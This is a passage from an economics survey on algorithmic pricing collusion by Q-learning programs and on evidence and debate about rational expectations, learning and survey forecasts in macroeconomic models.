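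But suppose their prices tend to move together, so that when one is a unit higher, the other is on average half a unit higher. Each firm then finds that raising its price by one unit reduces its sales by only 1.5 units, because the rival's higher price offsets the rest of the loss. Both firms conclude that customers are less sensitive to price than they are, and end up charging 4.8. If the two prices always moved one for one, the firms would charge the monopoly price of 6. They reach these prices without threatening each other or knowing that the other's price affects their own sales.

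*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that simple pricing software can systematically produce high prices when it estimates a wrong model of demand and then sets the price that is best under that model. This can happen even if the firms' programs aren't exactly synchronised.

### Programs that learn to charge high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether pricing programs could learn to collude without instructions to do so and without communicating. They simulated two firms selling similar products, each with a program that chose among 15 prices. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. For every combination of last period's two prices, each program stores an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge next,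 which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers. After each period it updates one of them. In the main experiment,

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period),

where δ is the weight on future profits. Each program normally charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random. At first it always picks at random. After 100,000 periods it does so 67 per cent of the time, and after a million periods about 2 per cent.

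Calvano and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. Nearly all runs continued until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is 0 per cent if profits equal those in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 100 per cent if they equal monopoly profits.

| Version | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
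| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Large random changes in demand | 70% |
| Another firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Little weight on future profits (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The gain of 16 per cent is close to the competitive level, since the limited choice of prices alone could produce a gain of about 12 per cent. The gain was also small for programs that could not remember past prices. This fits the theory that firms keep prices high because they remember price cuts and care about future losses from a price war.

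To look for such price wars, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period after both had finished learning. Both firms' prices then fell and returned gradually to their old level, usually after five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival typically cut its price to about 1.54. The program forced to undercut lost about 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits on average, and the price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

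In about half of the runs, the two programs ended up playing best replies to each other, which is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Across all runs, a program could have gained only about 0.2 per cent on average by switching to the best reply, so the high prices did not seem to result from gross mistakes.

### Slow learning and fragile collusion

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down. One typical case took 850,000, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Profits began to rise well before that, and firms could train their programs in advance. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

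*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies programs more advanced than Q-learning that sometimes learn collusive prices much sooner. It also attributes part of the delay in learning to rivals' random pricing. While a rival sets prices at random, it can't punish a price cut, so a program can't learn that undercutting leads to a price war.

Other design choices also affect prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews studies in which competitive prices return when programs face unfamiliar opponents, or when their random experiments favour low prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison of two kinds of program. Programs that learned only from the profit on the price they charged reached high prices, while those that also learned what other prices would have earned reached competitive ones. In that comparison,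 high prices came from statistical mistakes, as they do when firms ignore their rivals.

The price wars may not explain the high prices even in the original experiment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and again found high prices and the same fall and recovery after a forced price cut. They then tested the finished strategies with learning switched off, and concluded that the threat of a price war deters only price cuts that no profit-maximising firm would choose, and that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable cuts. This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' calculation that switching to a best reply would gain only 0.2 per cent. The high prices are well established, but their cause is still in dispute.

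Evidence from real markets suggests that the problem also occurs outside simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose in local markets with two stations after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. *Convergence to collusion* reports that the increase took a couple of years, about as long as human collusion took in another petrol market. Rising margins alone can't show whether the software learned to punish price cuts, estimated demand badly or did something else.

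### What competition authorities can do

Competition law in many countries prohibits only explicit agreements to coordinate prices, so firms whose pricing programs arrive at high prices separately may not be breaking the law. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that looking for overt communication is the wrong approach when programs can coordinate through the market. It also argues against banning all information exchange between programs, since some may be harmless.

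Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities can demand a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. But if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, a fall and recovery in prices after a forced price cut doesn't prove that the threat of punishment keeps prices high. An authority that looks only for punishment would also miss firms that overcharge because they estimate demand badly.

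A different problem with auditing prices is that the authority may not know firms' costs. In the example of the two firms that ignore each other, a price of 4.8 is too high if production costs nothing, but it is the one-shot Nash price if each unit costs 1.2 to make. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes simulations in which an audit missed high prices for this reason.

An authority could also try to disrupt coordination by making firms replace or retrain their software. In the experiment with new partners, this would have lowered prices sharply but only briefly, because the programs soon learned to raise them again. Requiring programs to factor in what other prices would have earned might have a more lasting effect. However, the evidence for this comes from simplified markets, and most of the research covers only two firms.

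## What surveys and estimated models show about expectations

Economists test the rational expectations hypothesis directly with surveys of what people expect. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, for example, has collected predictions of inflation, output and other figures every quarter since 1968 from about 40 US forecasters in business, government and universities. Economists also test the hypothesis indirectly, by fitting models of the whole economy with different assumptions about beliefs and comparing how well each explains the data.

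### Errors that forecasters could have predicted

Rational expectations rules out errors that forecasters could have predicted from what they knew at the time. If forecasters raise their inflation forecasts and inflation usually still exceeds them, they should have raised them by more.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko turned this idea into a simple test in 2015. They estimated

average forecast error = constant + K × average forecast revision,

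where the error is the actual figure minus the forecast, and the revision is the change since last quarter in the forecast for the same future date. K is zero if forecasters are rational and all have complete information about the current state of the economy, a combination that economists call full-information rational expectations. If K is positive, the average forecast underreacts to news, and if K is negative, it overreacts.

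*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports that Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a K of 1.2 for inflation three quarters ahead. With that K, if forecasters raised their average forecast from 2 to 3 per cent, inflation would on average turn out at about 4.2 per cent, ignoring the constant.

The result for inflation depends on the period. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, estimated a K of 1.53 for inflation from 1968 to 2017, but only 0.29 from 1984 onwards, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For unemployment, K was about 0.8 in both periods.

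### How rational forecasters can underreact as a group

Coibion and Gorodnichenko kept the assumption of rationality and dropped full information. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent, but underlying inflation has risen to 4. Nobody sees this directly. Each forecaster sees a different, unreliable indicator, and the indicators average 4. A rational forecaster moves only part of the way towards the indicator:

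new forecast = old forecast + g × (indicator − old forecast)

The noise in the indicators cancels out across forecasters, so the average forecast rises by 2g and is still 2(1 − g) too low. The ratio of the remaining error to the revision is

K = (1 − g)/g, which means that g = 1/(1 + K).

If K is 1.2, the weight on new information is 1/2.2, or about 0.45. The average forecast rises from 2 to 2.9, and the remaining error of 1.1 is 1.2 times the revision.

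None of these forecasters could have used the pattern to forecast better. They don't know the average revision when they answer, because the survey results come out later. They know their own revision, but a large one may mean either that inflation has risen or that their indicator was too high. A rational forecaster weights the indicator to balance these two possibilities, so a person's own revisions don't predict their errors.

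Stale information gives the same formula. If 45 per cent of forecasters learn that inflation is now 4 per cent and the rest keep their old forecast of 2 per cent, the average forecast is again 2.9 per cent. But this describes professional forecasters poorly, since only about 5 per cent of those in Bordalo and colleagues' data left their inflation forecast unchanged in a typical quarter.

### Individual forecasters often overreact

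Running the regression on each person's own errors and revisions tests rationality without assuming full information. Bordalo and colleagues did this for 22 series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a survey of financial institutions. These are some of the results from the first survey:

| Forecast | K for the average forecast | K for individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
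| Inflation (consumer prices) | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Real consumption | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |

K was positive for the average forecast in 17 of the 22 series, but negative for individual forecasts in 14. Individuals therefore often overreacted to news, but they underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates. The original estimate of 1.2 came from forecasts of the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces. K for individual forecasts of the deflator is too close to zero to reject rationality over the whole period, though Angeletos and colleagues found clear overreaction after 1984.

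Individual forecasters can overreact even when their average forecast underreacts. In the earlier example, suppose the indicators deserve a weight of only 0.3, but forecasters give them 0.45. Someone whose indicator shows 7 per cent forecasts 4.25 instead of 3.5, and someone whose indicator shows 1 per cent forecasts 1.55 instead of 1.7. Both have reacted 50 per cent too strongly. Their average forecast is still only 2.9, well below 4, because neither can react to the other's indicator. A K of 1.2 therefore measures how strongly forecasters react to their information, but it can't be used on its own to judge whether that reaction is too strong or too weak.

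Bordalo and colleagues explain the overreaction with diagnostic expectations, a theory in which people exaggerate the probability of whatever the latest news has made more likely. They estimate that forecasters react about 50 per cent more strongly to news than rational forecasters would. The theory also correctly predicts that overreaction is weaker for series in which changes last longer. It doesn't explain why forecasters underreact to news about short-term interest rates.

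Careless answers could also make K negative. If someone types 3.5 instead of 3, the revision is too high and the later error too low. If otherwise rational forecasters made such slips independently each quarter, K would equal −0.5 times the share of the variance of revisions that is due to slips. Slips would have to account for 44 per cent of this variance to produce the −0.22 for nominal GDP, which seems too much for professionals. Bordalo and colleagues also compared errors at one horizon with revisions at another, so that a single slip couldn't affect both, and still found overreaction. Forecasters would also gain little from exaggerating to attract attention, because the Survey of Professional Forecasters is anonymous.

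### Too little at first, too much later

A single coefficient averages over everything that happens after a piece of news, so Angeletos and colleagues followed average forecasts for 20 quarters after two kinds of shock, one that drives most of the business-cycle movement in US unemployment and one that does the same for inflation. Forecasts rose too little at first. They were too high after four to five quarters for unemployment and six to eight for inflation, because forecasters expected the effects to last longer than they did.

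This reversal appears if forecasters have noisy information and also overestimate how long shocks last, but noisy information alone can't produce it. Suppose unemployment jumps by 1 point and 80 per cent of the rise carries over from each quarter to the next. Forecasters see unemployment with some noise and give each new observation a weight of 0.4. The table compares average one-quarter-ahead forecasts when forecasters know that 80 per cent carries over and when they think 95 per cent does.

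| Quarters after the shock | Rise in unemployment | Forecast if they assume 80% | Forecast if they assume 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

If forecasters know the true persistence, their forecasts catch up with unemployment but never overshoot it; otherwise, their forecasts overshoot from the third quarter on. Investors and laboratory participants who extrapolate trends make a similar mistake.

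Level-k reasoning and cognitive discounting cannot explain the overshooting, which is further evidence against applying them to ordinary business cycles. Adaptive expectations can make average forecasts sluggish, but Angeletos and colleagues point out that they don't explain why individual inflation forecasts are not sluggish in the same way. Adaptive expectations also don't explain why one forecaster's revisions help predict another's errors, which suggests that forecasters have different information.

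The exact timing of the reversal is uncertain, but the pattern also appeared after other shocks, such as oil price rises, and in Blue Chip forecasts. The evidence for the general public is weaker. In the University of Michigan's household survey, expectations of rising unemployment peaked about a quarter late, and the answers about inflation were too noisy to show a clear pattern.

### Errors that are predictable only in hindsight

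An economist who estimates K from 50 years of data has information that no forecaster had in 1975. Forecasters who had seen inflation fade quickly in the past had good reason to expect the same in the early 1970s. When inflation persisted, they underestimated it repeatedly until they had learned from the new data. A regression run decades later would show that these errors were predictable, although nobody at the time could have been sure that inflation had changed.

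The fall in K for inflation after 1984 fits this account better than the noisy-information account. Under noisy information, an unusual indicator is more likely to be noise when inflation is calmer, so rational forecasters should give it less weight and K should rise. But K for unemployment hardly changed, so slow learning about the 1970s can't be the full explanation.

Interest rates are another example. They trended down for most of the period from the early 1980s to 2016, and Bordalo and colleagues found that average forecasts for the coming year were about half a percentage point too high. Forecasters may not have been irrational to err in the same direction for so long, because each year they had to judge whether the decline would continue. Regressions over a whole sample can't fully separate people who misuse their information from people who are still learning how the economy works.

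### Can learning replace habits and indexation?

In the data, output and inflation respond slowly to shocks, but in the basic New Keynesian model with rational expectations they respond at once. Economists usually fix this by adding habits, which make people reluctant to change their consumption quickly, and indexation, which means that between price reviews firms automatically raise prices in line with past inflation.

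Learning can have the same effect. Suppose inflation equals 0.99 times the inflation people expect next quarter, plus a shock that lasts one quarter. Under rational expectations, inflation returns to normal the quarter after the shock. But if people believe that 80 per cent of inflation carries over each quarter, and know only last quarter's figure when they forecast next quarter's, they expect 64 per cent of last quarter's inflation. A shock of 1 point is then followed by inflation of 0.63 and then 0.40. A model with rational expectations produces the same path if firms index their prices to 63 per cent of past inflation.

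Milani (2007), in *Expectations, learning and macroeconomic persistence*, compared these explanations by fitting a model with habits, indexation and constant-gain learning to US output, inflation and interest rates from 1960 to 2004. With learning, the estimates of habits and indexation fell close to zero, and the model fitted better than with rational expectations. Milani also estimated the gain instead of choosing it, which removed one way for a researcher to influence the result. Milani (2006) had found similar results in a model where people plan many periods ahead.

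The result doesn't carry over fully to larger models. Slobodyan and Wouters (2012), in *Learning in an estimated medium-scale DSGE model*, used a model with investment, sticky wages and many other features. (DSGE stands for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium, the class of models that includes the New Keynesian one.) When people knew the right forecasting equations and learned only the coefficients, the results were almost the same as under rational expectations. The model could fit the data significantly better when people used less information to forecast, but learning did not systematically change the estimated frictions.

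In another paper from the same year, *Learning in a Medium-Scale DSGE Model with Expectations Based on Small Forecasting Models*, Slobodyan and Wouters let people forecast with much smaller equations than rational expectations would require. This model fitted the data better than the rational expectations version, and it could explain them with price and wage shocks that were less persistent. In the model, people gradually came to believe that rises in inflation would not last, which helped explain why US inflation became lower and steadier. According to a preliminary version, *Estimating a medium–scale DSGE model with expectations based on small forecasting models* (2008), the model's inflation forecasts were closer to survey answers than rational forecasts were. But the estimated habits were stronger than under rational expectations, the opposite of Milani's result.

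### A fairer opponent for learning

In standard estimated models with rational expectations, people observe every shock as it happens. Models with learning change both what people know and how they use it. To separate these changes, Levine, Pearlman and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Developments in DSGE Modelling*, added a version with imperfect information. In this version, people know the model but have to infer the shocks from only the current interest rate and last quarter's output and inflation.

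One study fitted five versions of a small New Keynesian model to US data from 1984 to 2008. Each version's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, so a lead of 4.6 points means the data are about 100 times more probable under the higher-scoring version.

| How people form expectations | Score |
|---|---|
| Rational, full information | 1656 |
| Adaptive | 1666 |
| Some rational with full information, some adaptive | 1672 |
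| Rational, imperfect information | 1692 |
| Some rational with imperfect information, some adaptive | 1708 |

A model with adaptive expectations fits much better than one with rational expectations and full information, but 26 points worse than one in which rational people have realistic data. Earlier findings that learning models fit better than the full-information model are therefore weak evidence that people are irrational. A model that mixes adaptive and rational expectations fits best, so adaptive expectations still help explain the data.

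Extra parameters alone don't explain these differences, because the score penalises needless flexibility by averaging over all the parameter values that the researchers considered plausible beforehand. A more serious limitation is that the model has no habits or indexation. Anything that delays the economy's responses will therefore improve its fit, so the ranking might change in a model that already had other sources of delay.

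A model's fit to output and inflation may not be enough to show whether people are rational. Angeletos and Huo showed that, under certain conditions, an economy of rational people with different information behaves exactly like one in which everyone has the same information, discounts the future more heavily and bases decisions partly on the past. Models of the two economies could therefore fit the same data equally well. Survey forecasts provide separate evidence on beliefs, and Angeletos and Huo used them to measure how incomplete people's information is. They found it incomplete enough to explain much of the sluggishness in inflation and spending.

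### Using survey answers in place of a theory

Economists can also put survey forecasts directly into a model without assuming how people form them. Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, calculated how much households would spend after a shock if their forecasts of income and interest rates matched the average survey answers. In models where households differ and many spend a large part of any extra income, total consumption responded as slowly as in the data, even without assuming consumption habits. In a model with a single representative household, consumption responded too little.

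Cai attributes the slow response to households misunderstanding feedback. When demand rises, incomes rise partly because of the original shock and partly because people spend their extra income. Households mistake some of the income from this spending for the effect of a larger or longer-lasting shock, so they expect higher incomes and spend more. This raises incomes again and seems to confirm their belief.

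This mistake changes the advice to central banks. Under rational expectations, a bank can stabilise output by moving its interest rate gradually, because people foresee the later changes and respond in advance. Cai compared a gradual rule with a faster one that stabilised output equally well under rational expectations. When people understood the feedback imperfectly, the gradual rule did worse, because they took the slow start to mean that the bank would do little. The calculation uses professional forecasts to represent households' beliefs, which may be less accurate and slower to change.

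## The dispute over which assumption to use

Surveys show that people's forecasts are often wrong in predictable ways, yet rational expectations remains the usual assumption in macroeconomics. The main argument for keeping it, even if it describes people inaccurately, is that a model needs some assumption about beliefs and there is no obvious replacement.

### One way to be right

Moll quotes Thomas Sargent's version of the argument, that there is only one way to be correct but "an infinite number of ways to be wrong". In the crop market, suppliers with rational expectations expect a price of 8. Without that assumption, they might expect last season's price, an average of past prices or almost anything else, and economists can't choose among these using the supply and demand equations alone. Sargent found it ironic that economists who make the people in their models less clever have to be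 cleverer themselves, because the models become larger and harder to estimate.

Economists call this range of possibilities the "wilderness". Sargent took the word from a 1980 article by Christopher Sims and applied it to irrational expectations and bounded rationality. But as Moll points out, Sims had written of the "wilderness of disequilibrium economics", which at the time usually meant models in which prices fail to balance supply and demand, so some people can't buy or sell as much as they want. Most learning models depart much less from standard theory. In the crop market, the price still balances supply and demand every season and suppliers still plant the best amount given their forecast, so the economist has to choose only how they forecast.

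Assuming rational expectations also doesn't settle what people expect, because the answer depends on the model, and economists have many models. Frydman and Goldberg (2010) note in *Life After “Rational Expectations”?* that Muth equated people's forecasts with those of the relevant economic theory, and then took the model at hand to be that theory. Suppose one economist thinks that suppliers bring 12 + 6 × expected price to the crop market, and another thinks they bring 12 + 3 × expected price. The first concludes that rational suppliers expect a price of 8, and the second that they expect 11. Both assume rational expectations, but at most one has described the suppliers' beliefs correctly. Some models also have several rational expectations equilibria, so even choosing a model may not settle what people expect.

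### Free beliefs can fit anything

Lucas warned economists to "beware of theorists bearing free parameters". In the crop market, for example, the price is 17.6 − 1.2 × expected price, so an economist who may choose any expectation can explain any price. If prices were 9, 7 and 12 in three seasons, the economist can say that suppliers expected 7.2, 8.8 and 4.7. These expectations fit all three prices but give no prediction for the fourth season.

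Eusepi and Preston reply that learning models don't leave beliefs free in this way. Under adaptive expectations, the economist could choose how far people adjust their forecasts after an error. In a learning model, this number can come from a statistical problem that people are trying to solve. Suppose they think that inflation consists of a slowly changing trend plus temporary noise. Let q be the variance of the changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise. The best gain is then

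gain = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2.

People should move their forecast about 10 per cent of the way towards the latest figure if q is 0.01, 27 per cent if q is 0.1, and 62 per cent if q is 1. An economist can estimate q from inflation data and check the implied gain against surveys.

The economist is still free to choose which variables people use to forecast. In the estimated models of Slobodyan and Wouters, that choice largely determined whether learning improved the fit. Sargent suspected that many economists avoided estimating such models because they wanted fewer parameters, and bounded rationality usually adds some. But models with rational expectations also have free parameters, such as those for consumption habits and indexation, so a fair comparison has to count them in both kinds of model.

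### What happens when policy changes

Another argument for rational expectations is the Lucas critique, the idea that forecasting rules which fitted old data may change when policy changes. Under rational expectations, the model determines the new forecasts. Eusepi and Preston answer that people who learn also change their rules, and that knowing about a new policy is very different from understanding its effects on a whole economy.

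Suppose the government starts buying part of the crop, which adds 4.4 to the price for any given expectation. The equilibrium price rises from 8 to 10. Suppliers with rational expectations expect 10 immediately. Suppliers who have averaged 20 seasons of prices around 8 still expect 8, so the price jumps to 12.4 in the first season, and their forecast takes about seven seasons to close half of its gap with the new equilibrium. Under both assumptions, expectations respond to the policy and the price eventually settles at 10.

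Lucas came close to this view in 1986, when he described economics as the study of decision rules that are "steady states of some adaptive process". Sargent gave the pressing example of Eastern Europe after 1989. Economists could tell governments how a market economy works once people are used to it, but they had virtually no theory of how people become used to it. He also admitted that research on bounded rationality hadn't yet produced such a theory.

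Some economists who keep rational expectations model changes in policy as switches between regimes, where people know every possible policy and the probability of each switch. Eusepi and Preston cite an objection by Roman Frydman and Edmund Phelps, who argued that this does not remove the problem, because people now have to know in advance everything that could change. Learning models have a weakness too, since an economist who keeps the old gain after a change in policy repeats the mistake Lucas warned about.

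### When a forecast requires everyone's wealth

In a 2025 essay in *The Economic Journal*, Moll argues that rational expectations is least plausible in models where households differ. These models have become common because economists can compare them with data on individual households.

A small example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. In the first of two periods, households decide how much to save. Firms use these savings as capital in the second period, and the interest rate is lower when capital is more plentiful:

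interest rate = 15 − average saving

Households that own 20 or less save nothing. Richer households save 40 per cent of what they own above 20, plus a further 2 per cent of it for each percentage point of interest they expect to earn. The table compares two economies in which everyone has rational expectations.

| | Everyone owns 40 | Half own 10, half own 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth | 40 | 40 |
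| Average amount above 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Average saving | 10 | 11.7 |
| Interest rate in period 2 | 5% | 3.3% |

A household in either economy cares directly about the interest rate but not about its neighbours' wealth. To forecast the rate rationally, however, it has to know how wealth is distributed across households and how much each household will save. That saving depends in turn on the rate each household expects.

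Moll's own two-period example works in the same way, but households also choose how much to work, and their productivity varies by chance. A household's plan solves

value now = the highest possible (utility now + β × expected value next period),

where β is the weight on the future. The value next period depends on the household's own wealth and productivity, on productivity in the whole economy, and on the distribution of wealth and productivity across all households. The distribution matters only because it determines wages and interest rates, yet the household has to consider every form that it might take.

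An economist might represent the distribution on a computer by the share of households in each of 100,000 groups. A household would then track 100,000 numbers to forecast two prices. It would also need to know how people move between groups, which takes a table with 10 billion entries. Mathematicians call the general version of this problem the Master equation.

Households can't avoid the problem by forecasting from today's prices. The two economies in the table have the same total wealth and could have the same interest rate today, but their rates differ in the next period.

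Moll points out that rational expectations spread partly because it made models easy to use. Lucas described the economist's task as writing a computer program that takes a policy rule and predicts how the economy will behave. Rational expectations made this possible in models with a single representative household, but it becomes the main obstacle when households differ. Economists can easily calculate how the distribution of wealth changes over time. The problem becomes extremely hard only if the people in the model have to forecast those changes themselves. Economists often avoid this difficulty by studying small shocks, or a single shock that nobody foresaw, but these methods are unsuitable for financial crises.

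### Two defences

A defender of rational expectations can reply that people may act as if they had solved the problem without trying to. Muth had already said that rational expectations does not describe the "scratch work of entrepreneurs". Suppliers who average past prices, for example, learn to expect a price of 8 without knowing the slope of either curve.

This is a good defence when people face the same situation repeatedly and a simple forecast can be correct. It is weaker in Moll's case. People who forecast interest rates from past rates can learn the best forecast of that kind, but it may still differ from the rational one. Moll accepts that if people use rules simple enough to be practical, they may reach only a restricted perceptions equilibrium, in which they use the best-fitting version of a model that is too simple. In a financial crisis, they also have few similar events to learn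 from.

The other defence is that people may not need to know the whole distribution of wealth. If every household saved the same share of an extra dollar, average wealth would be enough to forecast total saving. The economies in the table differ only because poorer households save nothing. In 1998, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith solved a model in which households forecast from average wealth alone. The households' forecasts were almost perfect, because those that owned most of the wealth all saved nearly the same share of an extra dollar.

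Moll doubts that anyone forecasts this way either, and knows of no evidence that people use average wealth to predict interest rates. To Moll, a version of the method in which households forecast prices from prices seems more promising. In the two-period example, the value of a plan would then depend on the household's situation, the current wage and interest rate, and the household's beliefs about future prices.

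Krusell and Smith's result also limits what Moll's argument can prove. If simple forecasts are almost as good as rational ones, a model with rational expectations may predict the economy well even though nobody could do the calculation it assumes. The choice of assumption then matters most where simple forecasts are much less accurate than rational ones.

### How to discipline the alternatives

Economists can give up rational expectations and still restrict what people in a model believe. Woodford (2013), in *Macroeconomic Analysis Without the Rational Expectations Hypothesis*, looks for weaker restrictions under which people at least avoid obvious mistakes. For example, people might understand the model and reason about it, as in Guesnerie's eductive stability, or they might learn from what they observe.

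An economist who models people as learning from data can restrict the learning method they use. Evans and McGough do this by requiring people to be about as clever as economists. This requirement rules out naive forecasts in a market that those forecasts have made unstable, but it leaves plenty of room for disagreement about which method to assume, since economists themselves use different ones.

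Economists can also leave the method open and limit the size of people's mistakes. Moll suggests measuring mistakes by how much they reduce people's welfare, since people have little reason to correct a mistake that barely harms them. Such a limit constrains beliefs better than it constrains outcomes. In the laboratory asset markets, each person lost almost nothing from their own mistake, but together the mistakes kept the price away from its equilibrium. A rule that permits only mistakes with small individual losses can therefore still permit large booms.

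Surveys restrict expectations in a model more directly, since economists can put people's reported forecasts into it, as Cai did. Moll considers this a useful step but warns that the answers describe beliefs under current policy. To study a new policy, researchers would have to ask people what they would expect under it. Some do this with short descriptions of hypothetical situations, but each new policy then needs a new survey.

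Survey answers can also mislead because people who are unsure tend to give probabilities too close to 50 per cent. They therefore overstate the chance that inflation will exceed 10 per cent and understate the chance that it will exceed zero. The same people appear to expect high inflation when asked the first question and low inflation when asked the second.

Moll combines several of these ideas in three criteria for a replacement:

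- *Tractability*: people's decision problems should become much simpler than under rational expectations.
- *Evidence*: beliefs should agree with what surveys and other studies have found, including the large differences between people.
- *Response to reality*: beliefs should depend on how prices actually behave. In a familiar, stable environment they should be approximately right. In an unfamiliar one they may be further off, but they should still respond to policy.

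Moll doesn't claim to have found an assumption that meets all three criteria, but considers learning one of the more promising candidates. The last criterion has no agreed threshold, so an economist still has to decide how close to right people should be and how long an environment must last before it counts as familiar.

### Why some behavioural models fail the first criterion

The tractability criterion excludes the standard forms of two popular alternatives because both start from the rational forecast and then distort it. Cognitive discounting moves the rational forecast towards the normal value. If the normal interest rate is 5 per cent and the rational forecast is 3.3 per cent, as in the unequal economy, then with the earlier factor of 0.85 people expect about 3.6 per cent. But this calculation uses the rational forecast, which can be found only by working through the whole distribution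 of wealth.

Diagnostic expectations, in which people exaggerate whatever the news has made more likely, have the same problem. In the standard version, people multiply the rational probability of each outcome by

(rational probability after the news/probability without the news)^θ,

and then rescale the results so that they add up to one. If θ is 1 and the news raises the chance of a recession from 20 to 40 per cent, a recession gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and no recession gets 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. After rescaling, people think that a recession has a 64 per cent chance. To make this mistake, they need the correct figure of 40 per cent.

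Moll's objection also applies to models in which people are rational but have limited information, because these people still have to work out how prices depend on the distribution. All of these models have been useful for showing the effects that departures from full-information rational expectations can have. In a small model, the rational forecast is also easy to find. A defender of cognitive discounting could say that people merely act as if they had made the calculation, though this wouldn't make the model any easier for the economist to solve.

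An economist could apply the same distortions to a simpler starting point, such as a forecast from past interest rates. People would then underreact or overreact to a forecast they could plausibly make. But the economist would need to justify that starting point, which again raises the question of how people forecast.

### Change that nobody can foresee

Frydman and Goldberg object that rational expectations makes people foolish, whereas critics usually complain that it makes them superhumanly clever. A standard model specifies in advance how people will forecast at every future date, or at least the probability of each way they might change their minds. Investors who want to make money know that the economy will change in ways nobody has listed, so they keep looking for new ways to forecast. Anyone who kept to one method forever would miss opportunities for profit.

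In one of their examples, a model predicts price rises of 5 per cent a year, while half of all firms expect 6 per cent and the other half expect 4. The average forecast is right, but each group is wrong in the same direction every year. Frydman and Goldberg conclude that a market can look rational as a whole while everybody in it is irrational. This objection is less convincing against models in which people disagree because they have different information. In those models, someone whose forecast is too high one year may forecast too low the next, and nobody's own errors need be predictable.

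Frydman and Goldberg's alternative, Imperfect Knowledge Economics, places only qualitative restrictions on how people revise their forecasts. One restriction, based on findings in psychology, is that people usually change their beliefs moderately when they receive new evidence. Frydman and Goldberg use it to explain why exchange rates move away from their historical benchmarks for long periods and later return, but their model doesn't give the probability or date of the turning point. Its qualitative predictions can still be wrong, so economists can test them, but they are of limited use to a central bank that has to choose a particular interest rate. Frydman and Goldberg thought it too early to say whether the approach would work outside asset markets.

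A later version keeps more of Muth's idea. *Muth’s Hypothesis Under Knightian Uncertainty* (Frydman and Tabor, 2022) deals with uncertainty to which nobody can attach probabilities. It lets the equation for inflation shift in ways that don't repeat, and requires people's forecasts to be consistent with that changing model. Frydman and Tabor report that both inflation and inflation forecasts shift in this way. *Why the Rational Expectations Hypothesis Does Not Characterize Rational Expectations*, an essay by one of Frydman's co-authors, explains that rational people's errors can then be systematic for a while, but the direction and size of the bias will change.

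US inflation forecasts underreacted less after 1984, which fits this prediction, but unemployment forecasts kept underreacting about as much, which fits it less well. People who learn with a constant gain would also make errors whose pattern changes over time, so this evidence alone can't show that the changes were impossible to foresee.

### Economies too complex to learn

Evans and Honkapohja claim that rational expectations can emerge in the long run if people's environment stays the same for long enough. If learning takes centuries, as in some of the models of Christiano and colleagues, few real environments will last that long. The physicist Bouchaud (2026) takes up Evans and Honkapohja's claim in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* and doubts that people could learn rational expectations even with unlimited time in an unchanging environment.

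The main evidence is a game that Bouchaud and two colleagues adapted from the physics of disordered magnets. Each of N players repeatedly chooses +1 or −1, and player i earns

own choice × sum over the others of (Jᵢⱼ × player j's choice).

Jᵢⱼ is positive if player i gains by matching player j, and negative if player i gains by doing the opposite. These values are random but fixed. Two players with opposed interests are playing matching pennies.

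Three players are enough to create a conflict that no set of choices can resolve. If A and B want to match, and B and C want to match, but A and C want to differ, at least one pair will always be disappointed. With many players, such conflicts overlap. If the players in each pair affect each other in the same way, the number of stable outcomes can grow exponentially with the number of players.

The players learn by favouring choices that have worked well before. Sometimes they get stuck in an outcome that is far from the best available, and sometimes they never settle and their choices move in cycles or chaotically. Longer memories and some randomness help them. Bouchaud concludes, like Simon, that people in complex situations have to accept solutions that are good enough.

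Only part of this result counts against rational expectations. Players stuck in a poor but stable outcome may have correct beliefs about each other, since an equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the group. That case shows how history can determine which of many equilibria players reach. The cases where players never settle are a more serious challenge, because their beliefs keep changing even though their environment stays the same.

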